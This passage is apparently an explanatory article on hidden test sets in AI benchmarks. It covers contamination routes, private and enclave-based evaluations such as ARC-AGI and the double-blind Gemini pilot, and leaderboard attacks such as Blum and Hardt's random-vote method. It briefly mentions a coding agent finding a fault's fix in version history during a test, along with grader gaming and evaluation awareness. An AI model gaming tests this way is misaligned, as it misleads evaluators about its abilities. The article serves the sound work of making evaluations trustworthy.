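# Hidden answers and held-out test sets in AI evaluation, and how precision and testbed faults distort results

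## What does a held-out test measure, and why hide its answers?

An AI benchmark is a standard set of tasks that researchers, companies and governments use to measure what an AI system can do and compare it with others. Each task, called an *item*, might be a mathematics question, a photograph to identify or a software fault to repair. Each item has a *label*, or answer key, which is either the correct answer or a test that a correct answer will pass. A *grader* marks the system's responses against the labels. The grader can be a person, another AI model or a few lines of code that compare two strings of text. The score is usually the percentage of correct responses. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues also count the rule for matching responses to labels and the method of combining the marks as parts of a benchmark's content.

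A held-out test score is evidence of a system's ability only if the system has not already seen the answers and the testing setup has not distorted the result. Both conditions are hard to meet. Language models train on much of the text on the internet, where researchers also publish their benchmarks, and a different number format, server or time limit can change a model's responses. To keep models from seeing the answers, evaluators have mostly kept the whole test private or published only the questions.

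### Training, development and test data

Developers usually divide their data into three parts. The system learns from the training set. Developers use the development set, also often called the validation set, to compare versions and choose settings as they work. They use the test set to measure the finished system, and if they have kept it out of both training and development, it is a *held-out set*.

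Test items must be separate from training items because a model can score well on training items by memorizing them. A program that only stores each training item with its label will score 100% on those items and fail on everything else. Its score doesn't show how it would do on new items, which are nearly always what people care about. The textbook chapter *Validity* gives the example of a model that answers 430 of 500 questions correctly. People report that number because they expect similar results on more questions of the same kind.

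Held-out items make that expectation reasonable because the error rate on a fresh sample is an unbiased estimate of the error rate on the whole population it came from (Hardt and Recht, 2021, *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*). A given sample may be too easy or too hard, but samples don't tend toward either, and the likely gap between the two rates shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of items. The same sample can also test many systems. For k systems, the largest estimation error grows only as √(log k / n), so testing a thousand systems takes a few times as many items as testing one. This guarantee holds only for systems that developers fixed before the test. Once they revise a system in response to its score, the sample is no longer fresh, and scores can drift upward through *adaptive overfitting*.

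### Sequestered data in government tests

Hardt and Recht trace what may be the first split of this kind to a dataset on punched cards. In 1959 Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky of Bell Labs built a scanner and used it to record 1,800 letters and digits handwritten by 50 people. Woody Bledsoe of Sandia Labs asked for the data after his recognition method did worse in Highleyman's tests than he expected. He trained it on 40 of the writers and tested it on the other 10, and it got about 60% of the characters wrong. Chao Kong Chow of the Burroughs Corporation then used the same split and reduced the error to 41.7%. The comparison was fair because both men tested on the same ten writers, whose handwriting was not in the training data.

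Bledsoe held the test cards himself, whereas in sequestration a third party keeps the test data away from the developers. Sequestration is used mostly in government evaluation. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has measured automated systems since the late 1960s, beginning with fingerprint identification, according to NIST's *AI Test, Evaluation, Validation and Verification (TEVV)*. Its work on speech began in the mid-1980s, when many agencies had grown wary of funding artificial intelligence that fell short of what was promised. Charles Wayne, a programme manager at the US defence research agency DARPA, responded by introducing shared datasets and regular tests, and enlisted NIST (then the National Bureau of Standards) to run them.

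*Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987) sets out the rules of an early round. The organisers assigned about half of the recordings to training and the rest to testing. In the last week of February, the bureau sent test recordings to the two teams, at Carnegie Mellon University and the contractor BBN, who were to report their results in March. Because processing was slow, the bureau had cut the test from the 1,200 sentences originally planned to 100 for each type of recogniser. The teams were not to tune their systems on this test material.

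In speech recognition, the item is a recording and the label is the sentence the speaker read. The recordings were reserved for testing, but the answers still leaked because both teams had the list of 2,200 sentences that BBN had written, which included every test sentence. Pallett acknowledged that in some cases the teams had fitted their grammars, the rules a recogniser uses to narrow down the possible word sequences, to the whole list, including the test sentences. He also let the teams rerun the test sentences to compare algorithms, and conceded that reuse on this scale "constitutes training on test material".

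NIST later added evaluations of text processing, such as information extraction from 1999 and machine translation from 2001. According to Truong and colleagues, it measured every vendor's algorithm on sequestered data in its 2006 face recognition test, and it often keeps such data secret even after an evaluation ends. The newest programme of this kind is the AI Technology Evaluation, which NIST launched in July with three tests, on quantum dots, genomics and events in video (NIST, 2026). Developers submit their models, and NIST runs them on blind data in its sequestered environment so that the data cannot enter anyone's training set. Secrecy doesn't make the test data represent a wider population, and NIST cautions in its *FAQs* that readers should not expect similar performance on new data and tasks.

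### What memorising does to a score

Suppose that a system has memorised the labels of a share m of the items, and that on the rest it has a true accuracy of a. It gets all of the memorised items right and a share a of the remaining 1 − m, so the observed score is

m + (1 − m)a

If a system has memorised a tenth of the test items (m = 0.1) and its true accuracy is 0.6 (a = 0.6), it scores 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64, four points too high. The excess is m(1 − a), since memorising an item adds nothing if the system would have got it right anyway. This assumes that the memorised items are about as hard as the others. With the same tenth memorised, a system whose true accuracy is 0.9 gains one point and a system at 0.2 gains eight, so equal exposure narrows the gaps between scores. If exposure differs, the ranking can reverse. For example, a system with a true accuracy of 0.62 and no memorised items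 would rank below the contaminated system that scores 0.64.

Exposure is unlikely to be equal in practice. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites a machine translation experiment by Kocyigit and colleagues (2025) that compared models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Contamination inflated the larger model's scores about 2.5 times as much as the smaller one's. If both had memorised the same share of what they saw, the smaller, weaker model should have gained more. Presumably the larger model memorised a larger share.

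Anyone who knew m could calculate the true accuracy from a score s as (s − m)/(1 − m), but outsiders cannot inspect a closed model's training data. They can make a rough check by comparing the model's results on old and new items. Truong and colleagues recall that in 2023 GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, solved all ten older problems it was given from the programming-contest site Codeforces but none of ten recent ones. This suggests memorisation, although twenty problems is a very small sample and the recent ones may have been harder.

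### How much chance alone can move a score

A system that has memorised nothing will still score above or below its true accuracy, because another set of items would have given another result. If the system gets each item right with probability a, independently of the others, the result for one item (1 or 0) has a variance of a(1 − a), and the average over n items has a standard error of

√(a(1 − a)/n)

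For 200 items at 80% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.028, or 2.8 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so the margin of error is about plus or minus 5.5 points. Halving the interval takes four times as many items. With the 100 sentences of 1987, the margin at 80% would have been nearly 8 points. It would probably have been wider in the test for unfamiliar voices, where ten speakers supplied ten sentences each, because a recogniser that does badly on one voice will tend to miss several of that speaker's sentences.

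Memorisation causes a different kind of error, which a bigger test does not reduce. If the system has memorised a tenth of the items, its score is inflated by the same number of percentage points on 200 items as on 20,000. On a 200-item test, nobody could detect the four-point excess in the earlier example from the score alone, because the margin of error at a true accuracy of 60% is 6.8 points either way. Neither calculation accounts for wrong labels.

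The right confidence interval also depends on the claim. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces the agency's publication AI 800-3 of February 2026, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on the questions in the test, from *generalised accuracy*, its performance across the wider population of similar questions. The usual standard error, the standard deviation of the results divided by √n, is valid for generalised accuracy because it accounts for chance in which questions were included. It is too large for benchmark accuracy, where the questions are fixed and the only uncertainty comes from variation in the model's answers to the same question. NIST compared language models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and noted that two models may differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly on the wider population. Most claims about ability concern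 the wider population, so they should be reported with the larger interval.

### Five routes to the answer

*Contamination* occurs whenever information related to the answer reaches the system other than through the ability the test is meant to measure, so it covers more than memorised test items. Angulo and colleagues sort the routes by when the information arrives and what it is about. Information that arrives in training concerns the item itself, the evidence behind it, the event that later settled the answer, or the general pattern the item belongs to. Information can also arrive during the test.

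In the familiar case, direct contamination, somebody puts a benchmark on a website, a developer's crawler collects the page, and the items and labels end up in the training data. Training on reworded items also counts as direct contamination. Angulo and colleagues cite Yang and colleagues (2023), who trained a 13-billion-parameter model on rephrased test items that filters for overlapping text miss, and raised its performance to the level of GPT-4.

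Derivative contamination occurs when a test stays private but the training data contain the documents it was based on. *Benchmark Contamination* gives the example of a private clinical genomics test based on published case reports. A model trained on those reports can recall the associations they state even if no test item was in its training data, so the test is compromised from the start. The same problem arises in law and cybersecurity, where experts usually have to document the facts publicly before anyone can build a test on them.

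Temporal contamination occurs when the answer to a test item becomes known before the model's training data end. For example, an item may ask which gene causes a disease, given only the evidence from before the discovery. If the training data run past the discovery, the model is recalling the answer rather than predicting it. This can happen even if the item is newly written and shares no wording with anything online.

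Distributional contamination occurs when test items are new and private but follow a template so common in training data that the model can answer without doing the reasoning. There is no leaked answer to find. Models that score highly on newly written word problems often fail when someone renames the characters, changes the numbers or adds an irrelevant clause. To control for this, Angulo and colleagues ask evaluators to choose a family of such changes before scoring and to report results on both the original and altered items. A larger gap between the two results than chance would explain is evidence of distributional contamination, but not proof.

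Acquired contamination happens during the test run. A coding agent, for instance, may search a project's version history and find the very change that fixed the fault it is supposed to repair. No precaution with the training data helps here, and the benchmark's authors cannot rule it out in advance, because it depends on what one model did in one run. Angulo and colleagues match each route with its own remedies:

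| Route | What reaches the system | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The item, in any wording | Hold the item out; remove it from training data |
| Derivative | The source document | Track sources; write items that combine several |
| Temporal | The later outcome | Use questions still unresolved when training data end |
| Distributional | The familiar pattern | Alter or regenerate items while keeping the task the same |
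| Acquired | The answer, during the run | Clean and isolate the test environment; review records of the run |

Their central claim is that keeping a test private prevents only direct contamination. This is to some extent true by definition, since they call a case direct if holding out the benchmark would have prevented it. The claim is more informative about the remaining cases. Keeping a test private does not remove the case reports behind a genomics question from the web, the discovery of the gene from a model's memory, or the stock phrasing of word problems from its training data. The claim is slightly too strong for acquired contamination, because a system cannot download a test that nobody has put online. Privacy therefore reduces this kind of contamination, though the answer may still be somewhere in the test environment.

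The list deliberately omits *grader gaming*, where a system gets a high mark by exploiting the grader, and *evaluation awareness*, where a model recognises that it is being tested. Both threats can distort a score without conveying any information about the answer.

### Can outsiders apply the scheme?

Two coders who had not helped design Angulo and colleagues' scheme applied it to 41 documents: 12 system cards (developers' reports on their own models), 20 benchmark papers and 9 third-party reports. For the first capability score in each document, they recorded whether the text gave full, partial or no information on eight points. Five of these were the contamination routes. The other three were results for subgroups of items, whether the test could be regenerated, and the *elicitation budget*, meaning the software, computing effort and number of attempts used to produce the score.

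The coders agreed weakly, with a median weighted kappa of 0.21 and a range of 0.00 to 0.35 on the eight points over the 29 documents of the main round. Weighted kappa is 0 when two coders agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly, with partial credit for near misses. When one coder coded five documents a second time, the two sets of codes agreed at 0.84.

Some of the agreement scores are low because kappa falls towards zero when nearly every code is the same. Almost no document dealt with derivative contamination, so kappa there was 0.00 even though the coders gave identical codes 79% of the time. Rarity does not explain the low agreement on acquired contamination, which scored only 0.50 on AC2, a measure that copes better with lopsided data. The researchers had registered a threshold of 0.6 in advance. In ten of the eighteen remaining disagreements, the coders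 differed over whether the category applied. The researchers have since written a stricter rule, which nobody has yet tested. They concede that, with only one pair of coders, they cannot tell whether the manual was unclear or the two coders read it in idiosyncratic ways.

After exclusions and a ruling on the disputed codes, 38 documents remained. Of these, 13% reported the elicitation budget in full, and 92% reported at least part of it. Only 5% gave full information on direct contamination, the one route that a held-out set closes, and no document addressed all five. These figures cover what each document reported about one score, so some evaluators may have taken precautions they didn't mention, and readers can't tell which.

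## Who may see the questions, the answers and the model?

To keep a test private, evaluators have to decide who sees the items, the labels, the system's responses and the model's *weights*, another name for its parameters. They want to keep items and labels away from developers, who might train on them. Developers want to keep the weights from everyone else, because anyone with a copy of the weights has a copy of the product. Evaluators and developers have handled this conflict in five main ways:

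| Arrangement | Who sees the items | Who sees the labels | Who sees the responses | Who sees the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything public | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone | Developer, or everyone if the model is open |
| Public items, labels on a server | Everyone | Evaluator | Developer and evaluator | Developer |
| Private items sent to the developer's servers | Evaluator and developer | Evaluator | Developer and evaluator | Developer |
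| Model handed over and run offline | Evaluator | Evaluator | Evaluator | Developer and evaluator |
| Both sides sealed in an enclave | Evaluator | Evaluator | Evaluator | Developer |

### Public questions with public or hidden answers

HELM, Stanford University's collection of language model tests, is almost fully open. Its makers publish the prompts, the models' outputs and the scoring scripts, so anyone can repeat an evaluation or dispute a label. Truong and colleagues praise this openness but note that developers can also train on everything HELM contains, on purpose or by accident. HELM's medical version, however, withholds some items to protect patients.

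In the second arrangement, anyone can download the questions, but the organiser keeps the correct answers on a server. Developers run their systems on their own machines and upload the responses, and the server returns a score. Many contests on the data science site Kaggle have worked this way. Contestants see their scores on one part of the test during the contest, and the organisers use another part for the final ranking.

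Hiding only the labels stops a model from memorising a published answer key, but a developer can still pay people to answer the questions. This is cheap for photographs of animals and expensive for research mathematics, so the protection is strongest where answers are hard to produce.

### Encrypted answers and commitments

Outsiders can't normally tell whether an organiser changed the hidden answers after seeing the responses. One of two cryptographic remedies is for the organiser to publish the answers in encrypted form at the start and release the key after the test. Everyone then has the same file from the first day and can later confirm what was in it. However, anyone who gets the key early can read the answers, including a model that finds the file and key online during the test.

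The other remedy is a *cryptographic commitment*, which fixes an answer without publishing it in any recoverable form. It uses a hash function H, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length, in effect a fingerprint. For an answer y, the organiser picks a long random number r and publishes

c = H(r, y)

After the test, the organiser reveals r and y, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with c. The scheme is *binding* because nobody can feasibly find a different answer that gives the same c. It is *hiding* because nobody can feasibly work back from c to y. The random number is essential for short answers. If the answer were a whole number below 1,000 and the organiser published H(y) alone, anyone could hash all thousand possibilities and find the match.

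An organiser can also commit to the questions of a private test. With a separate commitment for each item, the organiser can open a random sample for auditors and keep the rest secret, though the opened items can't be used in a private test again. This would show that two models took the same test, but not that the answers were right or that the organiser had kept the questions from a favoured developer.

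### Private questions sent to the developer's model

Many leading models are available only through an application programming interface (API), which lets outsiders send questions to the developer's servers and receive responses. The evaluator keeps the answers, but the developer's servers receive every question in full and can store it, so the developer could work out the answers later. Truong and colleagues contrast this exposure with a school examination, where candidates have limited memories and are unlikely to spread much of the paper.

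Evaluators who test through an API rely on the provider's promises, usually *zero data retention*, an agreement that the provider will not store what the evaluator sends. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, warn that private items could still enter later training data by mistake, even if both parties are honest. Scale AI, which sells training data and runs private leaderboards called SEAL, also blocks models that may have seen its prompts through an API.

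*GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a privacy test for agents that operate computer screens, has a private set that its makers run against an API address supplied by the developer. They publish only aggregate scores. They recommend tying each run to fixed versions of the data, code, prompts and grader, and recording the submission time and number of retries. An auditor could use these records to check that two models were given the same test under the same rules, but the API's owner could still have kept the questions.

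### Models handed over to the evaluator

Evaluators can prevent this leak by running the model themselves. *Continual-ARC* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn over a long series of puzzles, has a private set of tasks. Its makers rerun a submitter's code on this set and never send the tasks to the submitter's machine, which "could keep whatever it was shown". NIST's new evaluations follow the same principle.

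Private puzzles can still duplicate public ones by accident, so *Continual-ARC* also checked for copies. It ran the solution program for each candidate puzzle rule on all 1,920 public tasks from two earlier puzzle benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, and dropped six candidates that each matched one to three tasks. After all its checks, 50 of the 98 candidates for the first part of the private set remained.

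This arrangement requires the developer to trust the evaluator with the weights. This is not a problem for open models, which anyone can download. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received an unencrypted copy of a leading closed model to protect a benchmark, though some evaluators get direct access to weights for other work, such as studying a model's internal activity.

### The three tiers of ARC-AGI

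The ARC-AGI benchmarks combine several of these arrangements. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, runs them to measure how well systems learn unfamiliar tasks. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, each item shows a few coloured grids before and after a rule is applied, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal.

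ARC-AGI-2 has 1,000 training tasks and 120 evaluation tasks that anyone can download, according to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026). Another 120 tasks are *semi-private*, which means the foundation sends them to commercial models through APIs. The last 120 are fully private, and the foundation uses them for final scores in its competition. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on that year's competition, describes the private set as "theoretically free from leakage".

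Competition entries run without internet access on four graphics processors for at most 12 hours. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* estimates that an open model with 27 billion parameters can produce about 21 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in that time, or about 62,000 for each test input. These limits keep the private tasks safe but rule out the largest models. The 2025 winners, a team from NVIDIA, scored 24% using a model with 4 billion parameters. The system in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), which depends on frontier models that can read very long prompts, scored 72.9% on the semi-private tasks. The two scores come from different tasks and budgets, so they don't compare the methods fairly, but they show how much of the field a fully sealed test can exclude.

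ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, and ARC Prize Foundation's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* accompanies them with 342 step-by-step recordings of people playing. The semi-private tier has 55 games. According to Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, the foundation opens these only to trusted partners, mostly the big AI laboratories. Scores on a third, private set decide the competition. The games have no separate answer key, because each game's program contains the condition for winning. A provider that broke its promise could store the screens and moves, which might be enough to rebuild much of a game.

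*ARC Prize Verified* sets out the ARC Prize Foundation's current rules. Every provider it tests must agree to zero data retention. The foundation keeps web search off because a search could expose semi-private tasks on the web. It tests each configuration once, for no more than $10,000. A commercial API qualifies only if it earns more than $10 million a month, on the theory that a company with so many paying customers has reason to build a model that works beyond the benchmark. AI laboratories may donate money or computing credits, but donors get no access to the semi-private or private tasks.

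For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation may report two separately labeled results, one from a standard harness used for every provider and one from a harness that uses the provider's own features for managing long conversations. It concedes that the semi-private tasks may leak to a limited extent over time, and plans to release a new version of the benchmark about once a year.

### Does the gap between public and private scores reveal a leak?

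In the meantime, the foundation compares public and semi-private scores. If a developer has tuned a system to the public tasks, its public score should be too high. If semi-private tasks have leaked, the semi-private score should rise towards the public one, so the foundation treats a narrowing gap as a possible sign of a leak. When it verifies an outside submission, it accepts the new score only if the two results differ by no more than 10 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 or 15 on ARC-AGI-3.

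The ARC-AGI-2 limit looks too strict for the size of the test. *Modality-Driven Search* reports 76.11% on the public tasks against 72.9% on the semi-private ones, a gap of 3.2 points, and treats this as a sign of limited overfitting. If the tasks were independent and each set were a random sample, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.761 × 0.239 / 120 + 0.729 × 0.271 / 120) = 0.056

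or 5.6 points. An honest system would then miss the 3-point limit more often than not. The foundation has matched the difficulty of the two sets closely, which should reduce the chance variation, but a gap of this size is still weak evidence either way.

The two faults can also cancel out, so a system that has trained on both sets may show no unusual gap. On ARC-AGI-3 the warning sign is reversed, because the public games are harder than the semi-private ones. The foundation already expects higher scores on the semi-private games, so a leak of those games would widen the gap.

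A sealed test also does not protect against practice on similar tasks. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to the digits 3 and 6 as green and magenta. ARC-AGI uses this colour code, but the prompt did not mention the code or the benchmark. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the newest version, describes this as strong evidence that the training data contained a lot of ARC-AGI material. The model could have learned the code from the public tasks, so this is not evidence that private tasks leaked.

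The foundation explains that a developer can have a model write and solve new puzzles of the same kind, check the solutions by program, and train on the successful reasoning. Training on millions of these puzzles would cover most of what could appear in a similar private test. The foundation believes something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not anyone intended it. It advises designers to make private items deliberately unlike the public examples. High scores on public games are therefore weak evidence. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports near-perfect results on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, but cautions that two of the models were released after the games and may have been trained on them.

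### Sealing both sides in an enclave

Handing over either the questions or the weights leaves one side exposed. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a test by Google DeepMind and four partners in which neither side handed over anything the other could read. The partners were the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), the Singapore AI Safety Institute (Singapore AISI), the benchmarking organisation MLCommons, and OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for computing on confidential data. Isaac, Messing and Lum call the method double-blind, a term from medical trials, where it usually means that neither patients nor doctors know who is getting which treatment.

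The method depends on a *secure enclave*, an isolated part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts. The chip creates a new key each time the enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops. Software outside the enclave can't read the key, so even the company that owns the computer can't read what is inside.

Before the parties send the enclave anything, they also need to check what software it is running, which they do through *remote attestation*. As each layer of software loads, the system hashes it, and the chip signs the list of hashes with a private key derived from secrets burned in at the factory. The manufacturer's certificate shows that the signature came from a genuine chip. Each party sends a fresh random number that must appear in the signed report, so nobody can pass off an old report as new. If the hashes match software that a party has inspected, that party can safely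 send its data over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.

An inspected program might still copy data out if its authors wrote it that way, and neither side wants to show the other all of its code. *Double Blind Evals* proposes the following procedure, which OpenMined's program PySyft coordinates:

1. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares the prompts and the evaluation code.
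2. One party rents and starts the enclave. Its only special power is to switch the enclave off.
3. Both parties ask for the signed hashes and check them.
4. If their programs need to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model and the benchmark to develop against.
5. Each party uploads its real data and code and may black out the parts of the code that contain trade secrets.
6. Each party reviews the other's code. For the blacked-out parts, software confirms that they use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
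7. When both have approved, the enclave runs the evaluation and releases the result to one or both of them, as they agreed.

The partners evaluated Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, twice. AVERI first tested it on reserve prompts from AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered hazards such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore AISI then used its own prompts to try to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses. The enclave protected the questions and the model, but in the first run AVERI's staff decrypted the responses and judged them by hand outside it.

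OpenMined had tested the method in 2024 with the UK AI Safety Institute and the AI company Anthropic, using the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Computer processing took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on and approving the computation. The 2026 pilot used confidential material on both sides, and its organisers still regard legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck.

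### How far the enclave removes the need for trust

An enclave is strong because it separates the parties. The cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to work together to read the data, which a user may reasonably think unlikely. In the pilot, however, Google owned the model and ran the cloud, and its services signed and verified the attestation reports. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this requires evaluators to place more trust in Google, the party they were hiding their prompts from.

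Two further gaps weakened the check. Google's code for running Gemini contained proprietary parts that the engineers could not replace within the project, so nobody could inspect all of it or restrict it to the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system and compare hashes, because each build uses private signing keys. The source code is open, though, and outsiders have validated the build process.

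These faults look fixable. NCC Group's *Google Confidential Space Security Assessment*, which Google commissioned in 2025, describes a version of the enclave system that also works with an independent verification service from Intel. A future pilot could use that service or another company's cloud. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, signed an agreement with OpenMined in March 2026 to research evaluations of this kind.

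Model size is a harder problem. Flash Lite ran on one NVIDIA H100 graphics processor, but the largest models need many linked machines. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* warns that the timing of messages between those machines' processors could reveal information about a model. The often-quoted slowdown of under 5% comes from NVIDIA's technical blog. Trask and colleagues report no measurement of their own for the pilot and publish no scores. They have shown that two organisations can complete an evaluation without exchanging their secrets in readable form, but readers can't yet compare the results with those of an ordinary API test.

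### Private questions and a public design

Keeping a test secret makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether its questions are good. To address this, Truong and colleagues want evaluators to keep a benchmark's questions, answers and scoring thresholds secret but publish its full design. The design covers the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so.

Truong and colleagues draw on economic theory to argue for secrecy. They treat evaluation as a game in which the evaluator sets a test and the developer then decides how to spend its effort. If developers know exactly what earns points, they will work on that and neglect the rest. Truong and colleagues cite Braverman and Garg (2020), who studied people trying to manipulate a classifier and found that the best balance between accuracy and wasted effort requires the classifier to be somewhat random. A hidden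 test set that keeps changing has a similar effect, since the same model may get a different score next time.

They also cite Ederer and colleagues (2018), whose model has a worker with two tasks and an employer who hides how much each one counts. As a simplified example, suppose a developer has 10 units of effort to divide between coding and mathematics. The evaluator will weight one subject at 0.8 and the other at 0.2, but the developer doesn't know which. Putting everything into coding earns either 8 points or 2, while an even split always earns 5. Both plans average 5, so a developer who dislikes risk will choose the even split. In the full model, this secrecy can beat the best open scheme if the worker dislikes risk and knows more than the employer about which task is easier.

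Other models support openness, as Truong and colleagues acknowledge. Ghalme and colleagues (2021) found that hiding a classifier can make it less accurate, especially if its designer doesn't know what people believe about it. In a model by Bechavod and colleagues (2022), people pool their experience to infer a hidden rule, which gives an advantage to those with better-informed contacts. Openness can also help if studying for the test makes a system better at the real task. None of these models was about AI developers, so they give reasons to expect secrecy to reduce gaming, but no estimate of how much.

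Truong and colleagues use the SAT, the American college admission test, as a working example. The College Board keeps current questions confidential and supervises the test, but it publishes the specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades in different groups. Outside specialists also review how the questions perform. In AI, the nearest equivalent is NIST's face recognition test. NIST keeps the images secret and publishes its protocols, error rates and analyses of demographic bias. Any company can enter, and NIST sells no competing product. Truong and colleagues still rate the openness of its design as only moderate, because outsiders see little of the specific tasks.

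The SAT comparison supports publishing validity studies, which few AI evaluators do. It is less helpful on secrecy, because no SAT candidate can practise on a million generated questions, as a model can. Developers can learn from a public design what kind of questions to generate, and the ARC Prize Foundation's experience suggests that this can undermine a private test even without a leak. If evaluators follow the foundation's advice and make the private questions unlike the public examples, outsiders get a less accurate picture of the test.

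### Who controls the secret?

Publishing a test's design does little to prevent bias if the people who keep the questions have a stake in the result. Truong and colleagues raise this concern about Scale AI, which sells training data to model developers and also ranks their models. Its private tests might resemble the data it sells, which would favour its customers. Scale has since built DualChem, a held-out set of 600 chemistry questions, with the government centre at NIST, and has used it to test about 30 models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The partnership gives an outside body some knowledge of the test, but Scale still ran the evaluation and reported the results.

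The best-known dispute concerns FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. OpenAI paid for the work, but Epoch did not disclose this until December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the benchmark for its model o3. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them, and admitted it should have been more open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems. There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement. But competitors did not have this access, and a developer can benefit from seeing a test even without training on it, for instance by choosing the version of a model that does best on similar problems.

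Epoch's remedy was a holdout of about 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. If a model did much better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, this would suggest that it had learned from them. With only about 50 problems in the holdout, the comparison can detect only a large advantage, because the margin of error at a true accuracy of 25% is about 12 points either way. OpenAI could also hire mathematicians to solve the holdout problems. Because most of the benchmark is secret, outsiders had little chance to find the faulty problems that Epoch later corrected. An enclave would not have prevented the dispute, since OpenAI had commissioned the problems and received them outside any test.

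## How does a hidden test set wear out with use?

A test set can lose its value even if nobody outside the organisation running it sees the answers. The organiser calculates each score from the hidden labels, so each published score carries some information about them. Developers who test many systems and keep whatever raises the score gradually fit their work to those particular items, which is called adaptive overfitting.

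### What a single score gives away

Suppose a contest has 500 yes/no questions and the server reports how many answers were correct. A contestant submits a set of answers and gets 310. The contestant then changes the answer to question 1 and submits again. If the new score is 311, the new answer is right, and if it is 309, the old one was. Repeating this for each question would reveal the whole answer key in about 500 submissions.

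A cleverer contestant would need fewer submissions. A score on 500 questions can take 501 different values, so it carries at most about 9 bits of information, where one bit settles one yes/no question. The key contains 500 bits, so no method could be sure of recovering all of it in fewer than 56 submissions. Organisers usually limit how often a team can submit, which slows recovery, but a contestant can raise their score a lot without recovering the whole key.

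### Random answers and a majority vote

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that raises a score with no learning at all. On a test with n yes/no questions, the attacker does the following:

1. Submit k sets of random answers.
2. Discard every set that scores below 50%.
3. For each question, choose the answer that most of the remaining sets give.

The score of a random set has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n) around 50%. The sets that survive the second step beat 50% by about 0.4/√n on average, so on any one question a surviving set is right only slightly more often than a coin toss. The vote adds these small advantages together. About k/2 sets survive, and the expected surplus of correct votes grows in proportion to k, while the random variation in the vote grows only as √k. A normal approximation puts the expected score of the final answers at roughly

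1/2 + 0.22 √(k/n)

as long as k is well below n. On 4,000 questions, 400 random submissions would produce a score of about 57%. The margin of sampling error on a test of that size is only 1.5 points, so the score would look like clear evidence of ability. On new questions, the same method would get half of them right.

Combining the random sets works much better than choosing the best one. The best of 400 would score only about 52%, because the gain from choosing grows with √(log k), as in the guarantee for systems that developers fixed before the test. Blum and Hardt stated that the gain from combining grows faster, with √(k/n), and Hardt (2017) gave a fuller proof in *Climbing a shaky ladder*.

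Kaggle protects its final ranking by basing it on separate items. When Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 4,000 labels behind the public scores and 8,000 behind the final ones, the attacker's answers to the 8,000 were still pure guesses. The public scores had little protection because Kaggle rounded them to five decimal places, and rounding interferes with the attack only if it is coarser than about 1/√n, or 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 items.

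A random guess at an open-ended question would almost never match the label, so an attacker would have to start from plausible answers, such as those of several different models. Ordinary development can resemble a mild form of the attack. If a team tries 50 changes to its system and combines those that raised the score, it will include some that raised it only by chance.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to publish less. Their algorithm, the *Ladder*, works with error rates, so lower is better:

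1. The organiser chooses a step size η, such as one percentage point. There is no published best error yet, so the first submission sets one.
2. When a submission arrives, the server calculates its error rate on the hidden labels.
3. If this is lower than the best published error by more than η, the server rounds it to the nearest multiple of η and publishes it as the new best.
4. Otherwise, the server repeats the old best. The contestant learns only that the submission was not a clear improvement.

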